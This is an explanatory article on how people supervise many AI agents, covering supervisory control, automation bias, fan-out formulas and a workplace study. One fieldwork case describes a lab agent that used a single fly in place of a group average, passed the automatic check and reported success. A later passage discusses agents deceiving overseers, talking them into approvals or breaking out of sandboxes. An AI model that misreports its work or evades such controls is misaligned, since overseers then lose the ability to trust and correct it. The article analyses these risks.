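# Supervising many AI tools at once: human attention, expertise and the risk of over-reliance

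## What it means to supervise automated systems

Supervising an automated system means being responsible for a task that a machine carries out. The supervisor sets the goal, watches the work, checks the result and steps in when something goes wrong, while the machine does the task itself, such as keeping an aircraft level or adjusting a valve. Engineers call this supervisory control, and since the 1960s they have studied it in aircraft, undersea vehicles, power stations and factories. It is now also part of office work that uses AI agents, which are AI systems that take actions with tools, such as running code, sending messages or buying things, to pursue a goal someone has given them.

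The US Federal Aviation Administration defines automation in *Automation* (2003), a chapter of its design standard, as a device or system independently performing a function that a person used to perform. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) argued that automation changes what people do as well as replacing some of it. When a lift's doors close by themselves, for example, the operator no longer works them, but has to notice a passenger who is about to step in and press the button that reverses the doors. *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984), the report of a workshop for the US National Research Council, gives this as the simplest case of supervisory control.

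Thomas Sheridan, the engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who chaired that workshop, explained the term by comparing it to managing people. A manager gives general directions, and the staff turn them into detailed actions and report back in summary. In an automated plant, a computer takes the place of the staff between the supervisor and the process. In the strict sense of the term, the computer also "closes the loop" by acting, reading its own sensors and correcting itself without further instructions, much as a thermostat does. The supervisor's work therefore comes in bursts and involves more thinking than handling controls. Sheridan and Hennessy recognized from the start that more happens in a complex system than one person can be aware of at once, and that even a supervisor with all the information might be unable to weigh it.

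### The five functions

Sheridan divided the supervisor's work into planning, instructing (which he also called teaching), monitoring, intervening and learning. Suppose a manager has three agents: one answers email, one books travel and one keeps a spreadsheet of the team's spending. The manager has to visit a client in Lisbon.

Planning means deciding what the machine should do by itself and when it should stop. The manager decides that the email agent may agree on a meeting time but not discuss prices, that the travel agent may spend up to 400 euros on a flight that lands the evening before, and that the spreadsheet agent should enter every cost under the right project.

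Instructing turns the plan into something the machine can execute. The manager writes the three sets of instructions in ordinary language and sets permissions to match: a payment card with a 400-euro limit, and access to one spreadsheet instead of the whole drive.

While the agents work, the manager monitors them. Monitoring, in Sheridan's sense, includes small adjustments that do not interrupt the machine. For example, if the travel agent is searching only for direct flights, the manager can tell it that one stop is acceptable while it keeps searching.

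Intervening means interrupting an automated system to redirect it or take over by hand. For example, if the AI travel agent chooses a cheap, non-refundable ticket for a flight that lands on the morning of the meeting, the manager can stop the purchase and either correct the instruction or buy a ticket personally.

Learning means using the experience to improve the next plan. Reading through the week's messages, the manager finds that the email agent promised the client a draft by Friday. The instructions didn't rule out promises, so the manager will add that rule next time.

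These functions repeat at different speeds. Sheridan and Hennessy describe a fast loop within monitoring, a slower one from intervening back to instructing, and a slow one from learning back to planning. Sheridan's short essay *Automation* adds a sixth function, diagnosing, between monitoring and intervening. After noticing that the travel total looks too high, the manager with three agents would still have to find out whether the booking or the spreadsheet entry is at fault.

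Sheridan had vehicles and industrial plant in mind, and AI agents do not fit his scheme exactly. In *The Work Behind Delegation*, Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026) watched 19 experienced software developers for about 40 minutes each as they supervised coding agents on tasks from their own projects, then asked them to draw how they worked. Planning and instructing had largely merged, because a plan in plain language is already an instruction the agent can act on. The developers also went through two stages that Sheridan had not separated, waiting while the agent ran and they did something else, and reviewing the finished work. Learning had partly moved from the developer's head into files of standing instructions that the agent would read next time. Participants had seen Sheridan's scheme before they drew their diagrams, so the differences between the drawings and the scheme are better evidence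 than the broad resemblance.

The same team coded 1,114 passages about supervision from 30 online discussion threads among developers. Of these, 366 concerned reviewing and 73 concerned monitoring. People do not necessarily write about what takes up their time, but the imbalance is consistent with an argument in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026). The paper describes a "Secretary Agent" that sorts and answers a research leader's correspondence, dozens of items an hour. She saves very little time if she reads every message before it goes out, but if she looks only at overall patterns, she will miss a reply that breaches a confidence. Baum, Kiener and colleagues conclude that supervisors must shift most of their effort to planning and instructing beforehand and learning afterwards, and set conditions in advance under which the agent must stop and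 ask.

### Levels of automation

How much of this the person does depends on how much the machine does alone. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a study of remotely operated undersea vehicles, set out a scale of ten levels of automation, which Parasuraman and colleagues later restated. Here is the scale applied to booking a flight:

| Level | What the computer does |
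|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing: the person finds and books the flight |
| 2 | Lists all the possible flights |
| 3 | Narrows the list to a few |
| 4 | Recommends one |
| 5 | Books the recommended flight if the person approves |
| 6 | Books it unless the person objects within a set time |
| 7 | Books it and always reports afterwards |
| 8 | Books it and reports if asked |
| 9 | Books it and reports only if the computer's own rules call for it |
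| 10 | Chooses and books without regard to the person |

A single level of automation leaves out a lot, because most tasks have parts that a designer can automate to different degrees. Parasuraman and colleagues distinguished four: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. The travel agent might search hundreds of flights without help but still need permission to pay for one. Calling it "level 5" describes the payment but not the search, during which the agent may discard flights that the supervisor never sees.

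Later scales developed from this one. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the scales from those for undersea vehicles to the levels of driving automation used for cars. For AI agents, it adopts the scale in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025). The scale's five levels are named after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. An operator directs everything and calls on the agent for help. A consultant answers the agent's questions while the agent leads, and an observer can only watch.

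Feng and colleagues treat an agent's autonomy, the extent to which it is designed to work without its user, as a choice separate from its capability. A very capable agent has little autonomy if it must ask before every step, while a program that can only use a calculator has a great deal if it runs all day unattended. A better model therefore does not by itself oblige anyone to supervise it less. If supervision is loosened, the developer, employer or user has chosen to loosen it and can be asked why.

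### Approving, watching and reviewing

Levels 5, 6 and 7 of the older scale correspond roughly to the three arrangements that come up most often in practice.

In the first arrangement, a person approves each action before it happens, which is the usual meaning of "human in the loop". For example, the Patriot air-defence system in its semi-automatic mode will not fire until an operator authorises it (Singh, 2025). In the second, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) gives the common name for this, "human on the loop", and distinguishes it from "human off the loop", where nobody is involved. In the third, the system finishes its work and a person reviews it later. *Principles into Practice*, a guide to the ethics of military AI, calls this "after-the-loop".

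The manager can use all three at once. Buying a non-refundable ticket needs approval. Outgoing emails wait ten minutes so the manager can stop them. The manager reviews the spreadsheet on Fridays, since a wrong entry is easy to correct. The choice in each case depends on how much harm a mistake would do before anyone noticed, and whether anyone could undo it.

DiNapoli argues that the image of the loop suits simple, linear systems but is no longer useful for complex ones, where it mostly reassures people. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, point out that the term "human in the loop" has several origins. In aviation the person was there to prevent harm, in the debate over autonomous weapons to authorise force, and in machine learning to supply corrections that improve the model. The user of an AI agent inherits all of these duties, on top of the work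 the agent was meant to help with. Unlike a control-room operator, who is employed to watch the plant, the manager in the example has to supervise while doing the job of winning the client.

None of the three arrangements guarantees that the person will catch an error. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, a study for the research institute Data & Society, Passi and Singh (2026) argue that effective oversight, meaning supervision that finds and corrects mistakes, needs four things: knowledge of what the system can and cannot do, sight of what it is doing, control over its behaviour, and the chance to intervene in time. In the agents they observed, builders had put most of their effort into intervention and rather little into knowledge and observation, perhaps because it is easier to add a confirmation button than to give a usable account of what the person is confirming.

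### What an AI agent adds

In the late 1970s a laboratory manipulator arm at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology could take a nut off a bolt under supervisory control. The operator placed the gripper on the nut, recorded the position, set the strength of the grip, recorded a half-turn and told the arm to pull. If the resistance exceeded a set limit, the nut was still on, and the arm made another turn. The operator could take over at any time. The arm worked on its own for short periods, but a person had chosen every step in advance, including the test for success.

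If a user tells an AI agent to "get me to Lisbon by Tuesday evening for under 400 euros", the agent has to work out which sites to search, which airports count as Lisbon, whether a six-hour stopover is tolerable and what to do when a page fails to load. Passi and Singh write that an agent takes over discretion, the judgement about how to proceed, as well as the action that older tools took over. They call the difference between what the user asked for and what the agent did the goal-plan-execution gap.

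In one laboratory observed during fieldwork, biologists asked an agent to compare how fast a group of fruit flies moved with a small light on and with it off. The proper method is to average each fly's speeds and then average across the flies. The agent instead used one fly to represent the whole group. That fly happened to be close to the average, so the answer fell within the permitted margin and passed the automatic check. The lead researcher found the substitution only by going back over the agent's steps, and called the result "numerically right but methodologically wrong". A robotic arm programmed step by step can fail to remove a nut, but it can't choose a different method and report success.

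Delegating judgement also weakens Sheridan's comparison with staff. Baum and colleagues observe that human assistants bring professional training and a sense of how the organisation works, and can say in conversation whether they understand the point of an instruction. A supervisor cannot count on any of this with an agent, and so has to write down commitments that colleagues would take for granted, such as keeping unpublished work confidential. Language models learn many ordinary office customs from their training text, so the supervisor need not spell out everything, but it is hard to know beforehand which customs an agent will follow.

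Delegation may also have more than one layer. Feng and colleagues define the "user" of an agent broadly enough to include another agent, which passes on part of the job. An orchestrator is a person or program that splits work among several agents and gathers the results. When the orchestrator is a program, the supervisor may never see the instructions the other agents act on.

### Over-reliance, complacency and automation bias

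As Sheridan and Hennessy remarked, people rely on a machine according to how trustworthy it seems, which may be quite different from how trustworthy it is. An operator who trusts a good system too little wastes time checking it or does the job by hand. The opposite error, trusting a system too much, has three overlapping names.

Over-reliance means depending on an automated system more than its reliability in the case at hand justifies. Parasuraman and Riley called this misuse in a 1997 paper on how people use automation. For example, a manager may be right to let a spreadsheet agent add up columns but over-rely on it by letting it decide which client should bear a cost.

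Automation complacency is monitoring a system too little because it has usually been right. According to the summary in *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* (Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues, 2019), the usual definitions also require that a failure result. Under that requirement, nobody is complacent until something goes wrong, so some researchers prefer to compare how often a person checks the system with how often they should.

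Automation bias is following an automated recommendation, or treating the absence of a warning as an all-clear, despite available evidence to the contrary. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of algorithmic advice in hiring, quotes the formal definition, which distinguishes errors of omission, where a person misses a problem because the machine did not flag it, from errors of commission, where a person acts on bad advice. The manager makes an error of omission by overlooking a double booking because no warning appeared, and an error of commission by leaving for the airport the travel agent named when the ticket lists a different one.

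*From Trust in Automation to Decision Neuroscience* treats complacency and automation bias as two related causes of misuse, which makes over-reliance the broader term. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of the experiments, concluded that the two are different but overlapping, and that attention is central to both. A manager who skips the Friday review because the spreadsheet has always been right is complacent, while one who sees a receipt that contradicts the spreadsheet's total but keeps the total anyway shows automation bias.

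## The idea of the person as a conductor of AI tools

People who write about AI at work often compare someone who directs several AI tools to an orchestra conductor, who shapes what the musicians play without playing an instrument. Management writers used the comparison before AI agents existed, and not always as praise. J. Richard Hackman, a Harvard professor who studied teams, argued that team leaders should behave less like conductors and more like the leaders of small jazz groups, whose players improvise and take turns leading. Fisher and Touzani (2025), in *Weary managers of the world, get ready to learn a new skill*, repeat this advice but give the opposite advice for teams of AI agents.

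Colin Fisher, who teaches at the UCL School of Management, and Sarah Touzani, who runs the company Waggle AI, explain the reversal by comparing human teams with AI agents. Colleagues in a human team work out who does what, learn from one another and settle into shared habits without much direction. AI agents do none of this unless someone programs them to, so the person in charge has to do all the coordinating. That person picks a model for each task, explains the task as carefully as they would to a bright junior colleague, checks the early results and asks for another attempt. Fisher and Touzani cite research by David Deming of Harvard and colleagues, who found a strong link between skill at coordinating AI agents and skill at leading people. Some of a manager's habits will not transfer, though, because charisma has no effect on an agent that has gone off course and an agent will not object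 to a badly chosen goal.

Microsoft made a similar case to employers in its 2025 Work Trend Index, a report on office work. It described the rise of the "agent boss" and advised leaders to bring in AI agents as they would new staff. According to the report, 36% of leaders expected managing AI systems to become part of their job within five years. Microsoft also proposed a new measure for companies, the "human-agent ratio", meaning the balance between agents and the people who guide them. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, has predicted organisations with tens of thousands of people and millions of agents, or roughly a hundred agents per person. A company can buy as many agents as it likes, but the number one person can look after depends on how long each agent can safely work alone.

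### Conductors and orchestrators

The software engineer Addy Osmani uses "conductor" in a narrower sense. In *The future of agentic coding* (2026), an essay for the newsletter Elevate, a conductor is a programmer who works closely with one agent, asking for a change, reading it within seconds, and accepting or correcting it before asking for the next. An orchestrator, always a person in the essay, hands whole tasks to several agents, lets them run unattended and reviews what they produce.

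| | Conductor | Orchestrator |
|---|---|---|
| What the person directs | One agent, on one function or fault at a time | Several agents, or one capable agent, on whole tasks |
| What the agent does alone | Very little, since it waits for a prompt at each step | Dozens of steps, such as writing code, testing it and fixing what fails |
| Timing | Back and forth in real time | The person returns minutes or hours later |
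| What remains afterwards | Often only the code | A record of each change, which colleagues can inspect |
| The person's effort | Nearly continuous | Heavy at the start (describing the task) and at the end (reviewing) |

Osmani gives the example of a new feature that needs changes to what users see, changes to the server behind it, and new tests. A conductor builds these one after another with the help of one agent. An orchestrator gives each to a different agent and soon receives three pull requests, which are proposed changes that a programmer reviews before adding them to the shared code. The orchestrator then has to make the three fit together, and may need to send the tests back if the other two agents changed something the tests relied on. Osmani expects programmers to move between the two roles, for instance by leaving a routine job to a background agent while working through a difficult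 algorithm with another.

Writers use different terms for this role. Fisher and Touzani call a person who directs a whole team of AIs a conductor, while Osmani calls that person an orchestrator. Osmani even has to explain that Conductor, a program that runs many coding agents side by side, is an orchestration tool. In music, an orchestrator decides on paper, before any rehearsal, which instrument will play which notes. This fits Osmani's meaning fairly well, because most of the person's influence comes from the task they write.

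Osmani argues that an orchestrator can get through far more work than a conductor because agents need so little from the person while they work. This is true only if describing the task and checking the result take less time than doing the work. He also cautions that code review will have to improve if all this code is "not to be slop".

### Anthropic's study of its own staff

The most detailed account of people working this way comes from Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (2026), by Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, combines employment records, logs of AI use, calendars and surveys with interviews of 17 employees. In August 2025, most staff Anthropic surveyed said they could "fully delegate" no more than a fifth of their work to Claude. In an April 2026 survey, 20% said their work had moved from doing tasks to managing Claudes, according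 to Infobae's *Anthropic redujo a la mitad la contratación de empleados jóvenes* (2026).

Non-technical employees are affected as well as programmers. *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes employees whose personal agents watch their email and calendars, turn messages into to-do lists and brief them before meetings. Non-technical staff also build their own software. *From AI agents to IPO ambitions*, in the Financial Express, describes a sales representative who made a customised dashboard and sales pipeline in three to four hours.

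Wilmers and colleagues compared the hours worked by agents and people. Total agent hours, including those of autonomous agents, passed human hours in March 2026. By August, the agents that employees personally direct were alone working six hours for every human hour, and in the research organisations the ratio was 19 to one.

These ratios compare agents' running time with employees' working hours, so a ratio of six or 19 does not mean that each employee supervises that many agents. According to Diario TI's *Anthropic registra una menor proporción de contrataciones técnicas iniciales*, the researchers assumed that everyone works 40 hours a week and added up the running time of every agent and subagent (a helper that another agent starts), leaving out waits of more than 30 minutes. One request that starts ten subagents, each running for an hour, therefore adds ten hours to the agents' total.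 Anthropic's staff probably work more than 40 hours a week, which would make the true ratio lower. An hour of an agent's running time is also not equivalent to an hour of a person's work.

The researchers also found that in sessions where an employee was directing Claude, Claude spent about 80% of the elapsed time waiting for the employee's next instruction. They conclude that human attention is now the bottleneck. The waiting figure alone is weak evidence for this. It may include nights, and an agent that finishes at six in the evening and gets its next instruction at nine the next morning has waited 15 hours without anyone being overworked. Someone who starts one agent and goes to lunch also adds to the total. Idle agents draw no salary, and Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, a commentary by a software engineer who studies failures in complex systems, points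 out that the researchers never consider whether keeping agents busy matters to the business.

The amount of text agents produce is a better sign of the strain. Wilmers and colleagues estimated how long a person would need to read everything their agents write in a week, at 250 words a minute. Hochstein lists the results: 12 hours for staff in marketing and communications, 26 in legal and policy work, 43 in finance and accounting, and 424 in engineering and research. Nobody needs to read every word, but a week has only 168 hours, so engineers at Anthropic cannot be reading more than a small part of what their agents write.

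Employees have responded with what the researchers call "meta-work", which means writing instructions, building tools to track agents, coordinating several at once and reviewing the results. Its share of employees' interactive sessions with Claude rose from 10% in autumn 2025 to 22% in spring 2026, and reached 29% in the infrastructure group. Hochstein's examples from the paper include giving agents performance reviews and having one agent check another's output. The percentages do not show how much of the working day employees spend managing agents, but they show that when employees use Claude, they increasingly use it to organise other uses of Claude.

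Anthropic is an unusual place to study because it builds the model its staff use, and one employee spoke of "eternal pressure" to move fast and use Claude for everything. Two of the four researchers are Anthropic economists, according to NDTV's *Entry-Level Tech Hiring Is Slowing At Anthropic. Its Report Explains Why*. All four caution that a laboratory working with its own models does not represent most companies. Some evidence from elsewhere suggests that agents' output grows faster than finished work. Diario TI summarises a working paper by Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang, who studied more than 500,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub. Successive generations of AI coding tools were associated with a 240% rise in commits (saved changes to code), but only an 80% rise in the number of projects and a 30% rise in published releases. Human review is an obvious possible reason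 for the gap, but the figures cannot separate it from other causes, and the developers were not randomly assigned to the tools.

### How far the comparison holds

An orchestral conductor has a score, so the conductor knows what the second oboe should be playing in any bar and can hear at once if it is wrong. A supervisor of agents usually has only a goal and a few rules. When Anthropic analysed about 400,000 coding sessions, it found that people made most of the planning decisions and Claude made most of the decisions about how to carry the plans out. In effect, the agents write their own parts, as the laboratory agent did when it let one fruit fly stand for a whole group.

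Some supervisors write something like a score, as Anthropic's engineers do when they draw up specifications for runs that involve many agents. But a person who specifies every step has already done much of the thinking that the agent was supposed to take over. People also tend to discover what they want by looking at a draft, so the score may still be changing while the agents work, which makes them harder to direct.

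A conductor also hears the whole orchestra at once, and hears the finished product. Agents mostly produce text and files, which a person has to go through one at a time, and Osmani's orchestrator does not see the steps in between without looking for them. A conductor can hear a wrong note because it clashes with the rest of the orchestra, but a wrong figure in a spreadsheet looks the same as a right one. Dashboards in orchestration tools usefully show which agent is working on what, but they can show that an agent has finished without showing that its work is correct.

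Professional orchestra players have trained for years, know the piece and listen to each other, so they can usually keep going if the conductor makes a mistake. AI agents may well be better at their own parts than the person directing them, but they lack the musicians' sense of the whole and of when the conductor needs to know something. One engineer at Anthropic compared agents to small children, who announce that a juice box needs opening as urgently as they announce a bleeding finger. Hochstein connects this with *Ten challenges for making automation a "team player"*, a paper from the early 2000s in which Gary Klein, David Woods and colleagues argued that an automated partner needs a model of what the people around it are doing and intend to do. Without one, an agent cannot judge whether its question is worth an interruption, so the person has to look at every request to find the one that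 matters.

Fisher and Touzani's claim that the person does all the coordination was fair in 2025 but is less accurate now. Some Anthropic employees have an agent that sorts requests from other agents before a person sees them. These employees are still responsible for the result, but they now direct part of the work through the sorting agent, which can also make mistakes.

The idea of a conductor also leaves out the work of coordinating with other people, because an orchestra has only one conductor. At Anthropic, which has more than 3,500 employees, thousands of people direct AI tools at the same time and have to agree with each other. The median employee spent 20% more time in meetings than a year before. Part of the increase is due to the company's growth, but meeting time also rose by 16% among technical staff who manage nobody. Wilmers and colleagues suggest that engineers now spend more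 time on strategy, which takes more conversation.

### The argument from ordinary delegation

An ordinary manager may be a better comparison than a conductor. Managers seldom have a score and cannot watch all their staff, yet companies function. *Keeping AI agents under control doesn't seem very hard*, published in the newsletter Understanding AI in mid-2025, makes an optimistic case on this basis. It replies to a 2024 paper in which Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and other researchers warned that competition might force companies, governments and armies to cut back on checking AI decisions because human checking is slow and expensive.

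The essay's writer accepts that approving each step does not work well. When he tried Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, he often did not understand what he was being asked to allow, grew tired of the requests and gave blanket permission for many common commands. He proposes borrowing methods that organisations already use for staff they can't fully trust. One is least privilege, which means giving a worker access only to what the job requires. This is easier with agents than with employees, whose duties vary from week to week, because a company can start a fresh copy of the agent for each task and confine it to a sealed-off computer (a "sandbox") holding only the files it needs. Nobody has to watch the agent work, and if the result is poor, the user deletes that copy and starts again.

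The other main safeguard is review before the work takes effect. Software companies already keep a history that lets them undo any change, run automatic tests, have an experienced developer read new code, and release it to perhaps one percent of users first. Other organisations handle important decisions in much the same way, with someone writing a proposal and others criticising it before anyone acts. An agent might design a factory in five minutes, but building it would still take months or years, so a week spent reviewing the plans adds little delay. Banks and hospitals could already work faster by dropping their checks, but they keep them despite competition because a serious mistake would outweigh the time saved. The writer also expects human review to stay useful however clever the agents become, since a chief executive who sees the blueprint may realise that she forgot to mention something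 she wanted.

One reader of the essay objected that a sandbox only holds an agent that isn't capable enough to break out, and that human approval only protects people from an agent that can't talk them into approving. The writer acknowledges that agents can deceive, but argues that organisations have long experience of employees with hidden motives. This assumes that the agent is about as capable as the people checking its work. Near the end, the writer says he doesn't really believe in superintelligence, and the reader pointed out that much of his argument rests on this. The argument gets weaker as agents become more capable, even if none of them is superintelligent.

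The other objection was that deciding what you want and checking what you get is more work than most people assume. The Anthropic figures support this. The essay predicts that programmers will have more time for reviewing because agents will do the routine coding, but agents have also multiplied the amount to review. Code commits per engineer at Anthropic rose about fivefold in six months. Managers of people handle large amounts of work they haven't seen by trusting experienced staff and checking a sample. Whether that is safe with agents depends on whether a sample would catch the kinds of mistakes they make.

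The safeguards also suit some jobs better than others. A coding agent can work in a sandbox on a copy of the program, where its mistakes stay until someone accepts the result. An agent that manages a person's email has to read real messages and send real replies, so it couldn't do its job in a sandbox that kept it from doing harm. Because a reply takes effect as soon as it is sent, there is often no natural pause for review. Delaying outgoing messages and capping spending, as the manager in the Lisbon example does, limits the damage, but the same person then has to check each delayed message and each purchase above the cap.

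## How many systems one person can supervise

How many agents one person can supervise depends on how long each can work alone and how much of the supervisor's time it takes when it needs attention. Robotics researchers turned this into a formula in the early 2000s, when they wanted one operator to run several robots. The formula is a useful starting point for AI agents, but it gives a higher number than people can usually manage.

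### The fan-out formula

In *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* (2003), Olsen and Goodrich describe a simple robot that has to cross a field of rocks and trees. The operator gives it a direction, and it drives until it reaches an obstacle, then stops and waits. Its neglect time is how long it can work unattended before its performance falls below an acceptable level. Its interaction time is how long the operator must spend on it to bring it back to good performance. The robot goes through these two periods again and again, so the share of the operator's time that it takes up is

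interaction time ÷ (interaction time + neglect time).

If each robot takes up a sixth of the operator's time, the operator can run six. Fan-out, the number of systems one person can keep working at once, is therefore one divided by this share, which simplifies to

fan-out = (neglect time ÷ interaction time) + 1.

The division gives the number of other robots the operator can attend to while one works alone, and the "plus one" counts that robot.

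Suppose each of a supervisor's AI agents runs for 20 minutes and then needs 4 minutes of attention, to answer a question, check the work and hand over the next task. Fan-out, the number of agents one person can keep running, is 20 ÷ 4 + 1 = 6. The supervisor deals with the first agent from 9:00 to 9:04, the second from 9:04 to 9:08, and so on. The sixth is done at 9:24, just as the first finishes its run. No agent waits, but the supervisor is busy every minute. If one agent needs five minutes instead of four, every later agent starts late.

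The formula applies to identical systems. For a mixed set, *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments* (Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues, 2005) instead tests whether each system's neglect time is long enough for the supervisor to deal with all the others. Suppose the manager's email agent can go ten minutes unattended and then needs two minutes of attention, while the travel agent can go an hour but then needs fifteen minutes. Together they take up just over a third of the manager's time, but the email agent will go unattended for too long whenever the travel agent needs its fifteen minutes, unless the manager interrupts that work.

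Neglect time also depends on the standard the supervisor sets, because a robot can go longer without attention if slower progress is acceptable. Crandall and colleagues measured this with 40 students who steered simulated robots through mazes while other tasks competed for their attention. After 30 seconds without attention, a robot following a list of points on a map still worked at about 40% of its capacity, while a robot that had been told only which way to turn at the next junction had almost stopped making progress. A claim that someone can run ten agents therefore means little unless we also know how good the agents' work had to be.

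### Waiting, reorientation and the 70% limit

The basic formula leaves no room for delay. In *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (2008), Cummings and Mitchell added the time that drones spend waiting for their operator. People solve complex problems one at a time, so when two drones need help together, one has to queue. A drone may also wait because the operator hasn't noticed that it needs help. Their version of the formula is

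fan-out = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + waiting time) + 1.

Cummings and Mitchell count reorientation, the time an operator needs to understand a drone's situation again after returning to it, as part of interaction time. If waiting and reorientation together add 2 minutes per round to the example, the result is 20 ÷ 6 + 1, or about 4.3, so the supervisor can run four agents instead of six. The correction is rough because the formula counts waiting and reorientation in the same way, even though the supervisor is usefully busy with another agent while one waits. Cummings and Mitchell offer the corrected figure as a more cautious upper limit, not as a prediction of how many vehicles a person could control.

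Another way to leave room is to limit the share of time the supervisor is busy. Several simulator studies found that operators performed significantly worse once they were busy more than 70% of the time. In the example, each agent takes up 4 of the supervisor's minutes in every 24, or about 17%. Four agents take up 67% and five take up 83%, so a 70% limit also allows four. If the supervisor spends the extra 2 minutes reorienting, though, each agent takes up 6 minutes in every 26, and the limit allows only three.

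Nobody knows how much time to allow for reorientation. Olsen and Goodrich thought that regaining context was probably the largest limit on fan-out, however capable the robot, and expected it to take longer with more robots. Cummings and Mitchell could not measure this time separately, because their software recorded when an operator selected a drone but not when the operator understood what was going on.

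### Why requests pile up

Real agents finish at irregular intervals rather than every four minutes. Two may need help in the same minute, and then none may need any for the next ten. The supervisor cannot save the quiet minutes for later, so agents sometimes have to wait even though the supervisor is idle at other times.

Queueing theory has a standard model for this, originally for a repairer who looks after several machines. The table shows its results for the same agents, assuming that their running times vary randomly, averaging 20 minutes, and that the attention they need also varies, averaging 4 minutes.

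| Agents | Supervisor busy, regular requests | Supervisor busy, random requests | Average wait, random requests | Agents at work on average, random requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50% | 47% | 1.5 minutes | 2.4 |
| 4 | 67% | 60% | 2.6 minutes | 3.0 |
| 5 | 83% | 72% | 4.0 minutes | 3.6 |
| 6 | 100% | 81% | 5.7 minutes | 4.0 |
| 8 | more than there is time for | 93% | 10.4 minutes | 4.6 |

With six agents, the supervisor is free for almost a fifth of the time, yet the average request waits longer than it takes to answer. Adding two more agents nearly doubles the wait and gets little more work done. However many agents there are, no more than five can be working on average, because each 4 minutes of the supervisor's attention produces 20 minutes of work. The others wait, which may partly explain why agents at Anthropic spent about 80% of their session time waiting for instructions.

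Olsen and Goodrich call this levelling-off a plateau and suggest finding it by experiment, giving an operator more and more robots until another one no longer improves the result. This takes many trials, but it accounts for the delays that the formula leaves out.

### Experiments with drones and missiles

Military researchers studied these limits because the US Department of Defense wanted one person to control several drones. In 2007, a single Predator drone needed a crew of two. In *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control* (2007), Cummings, Bruni and colleagues compared several research groups' experiments, most of which were run in simulators.

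| Vehicles | What the operator still had to do | Number per operator |
|---|---|---|
| Small reconnaissance drones | Navigate and work the cameras, with automated help | 1, or 2 if the automation was reliable |
| Drones with automated planning | Approve or veto the computer's decisions | Up to 4 |
| Combat drones that propose targets and routes | Accept, reject or replace each plan | 4, after tests with 4, 6 and 8 |
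| Combat drones attacking air defences | Manage the schedule and change plans | About 5 |
| Search munitions that coordinate among themselves | Set overall goals | Up to 8 |
| Tomahawk cruise missiles | Change the missiles' missions in flight | Up to 12 |

One person can supervise more vehicles when each vehicle needs less from them. An operator who flies a drone by hand has little attention left for anything else, while a missile that flies and navigates by itself needs a person only when its mission changes. The figures are otherwise hard to compare because studies used "controlling" a vehicle to mean different things. The figure for search munitions was also based on abilities that the munitions did not yet have in service.

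In the missile experiment, 42 US Navy personnel supervised 8, 12 or 16 missiles. With 16, they performed significantly worse on three measures and knew less about what was happening. Studies of air traffic controllers found a similar decline when they handled 17 aircraft instead of 10 or 11.

An operator can also supervise many vehicles and still make poor decisions. In the experiment where combat drones proposed their own targets, the proposals were usually correct and operators got used to accepting them. At higher levels of automation, more of the things the operators destroyed were not targets.

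Cummings and Mitchell looked at what happens inside the waiting time. They gave 12 people, most of them with military and flying experience, four simulated drones on a mission to destroy air defences. Each person did two 30-minute sessions, one with seven unexpected changes of plan and one with 13. The participants used one of four displays:

- a table of times and targets
- the same information as a coloured timeline
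- a timeline that also marked busy periods ahead and recommended changes
- a timeline with automatic arming and firing, which the operator had 30 seconds to veto

On average, drones waited 35 seconds in queues, 82 seconds while an operator worked on their problem, and 264 seconds because the operator had not noticed that they needed help. This last kind of delay made up 63% of all waiting in the easier sessions and 72% in the harder ones. The researchers counted it only when the operator was doing nothing else, so the operators had time to help, and a limit on busy time would not have prevented it.

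Adding the delays to the formula cut the estimated number of drones one person could supervise by 36% with automatic firing and by up to 67% with the other displays. The display that recommended changes did badly when plans changed often, because operators became absorbed in perfecting the future schedule and lost track of what the drones were doing at the time. Only three people used each display, so the percentages are rough, but the result gives reason to doubt that more on-screen advice always lets a person supervise more systems.

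### Ratios in current use

Developers who run AI coding agents report similar numbers. In *ParallelPilot* (2026), Long, Shi and colleagues interviewed 14 experienced users, mostly researchers and interns, at their organisation. Eight said they usually ran three sessions at once, and most ran two to four. Their maximums ranged from three to eight, except that one developer sometimes gave small, isolated repairs to 20 cloud sessions.

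Developers in the interviews also failed to notice waiting systems, as happened in the drone experiment. They watched for a spinning icon to stop, and sometimes found that an agent had been waiting some time for an answer. They most often missed errors and requests for clarification, which needed the quickest response.

Robotaxi services have far more cars on the road than remote staff to help them. Each car drives itself and sends a request for help only when it meets something it cannot interpret, such as an unusual road closure. A remote assistant looks at the scene and answers the question or suggests a path, and the car continues. In an invented example where a car drives for 100 minutes between requests and each request takes one minute, the formula gives 101 cars per assistant, and the 70% limit would still allow about 70. The ratio is high because the interaction time is short and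 the neglect time is long.

The interaction time is short because the question is narrow and the assistant can answer it from what is in front of the car, without knowing where it has been. Any free assistant can therefore take the next request, which shortens queues. The cars do not depend on each other's work, and a waiting car can usually stop. A stopped car may block a street, but it does not keep adding to a mistake.

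An assistant who answers requests can help only when the car detects that it has a problem. Averages also understate the workload when many cars need help for the same reason. A power cut that put out the traffic lights across a city could produce a day's worth of requests in a few minutes.

### The ParallelPilot experiment

After the interviews, Long and colleagues built a tool to help with the parts of supervision that the developers found hardest. Its planning screen shows which tasks depend on each other or change the same file, and proposes an order for them. A logger keeps the history of each session and short summaries. A dashboard shows every agent on one page, and an agent's card turns yellow and blinks when it needs an answer.

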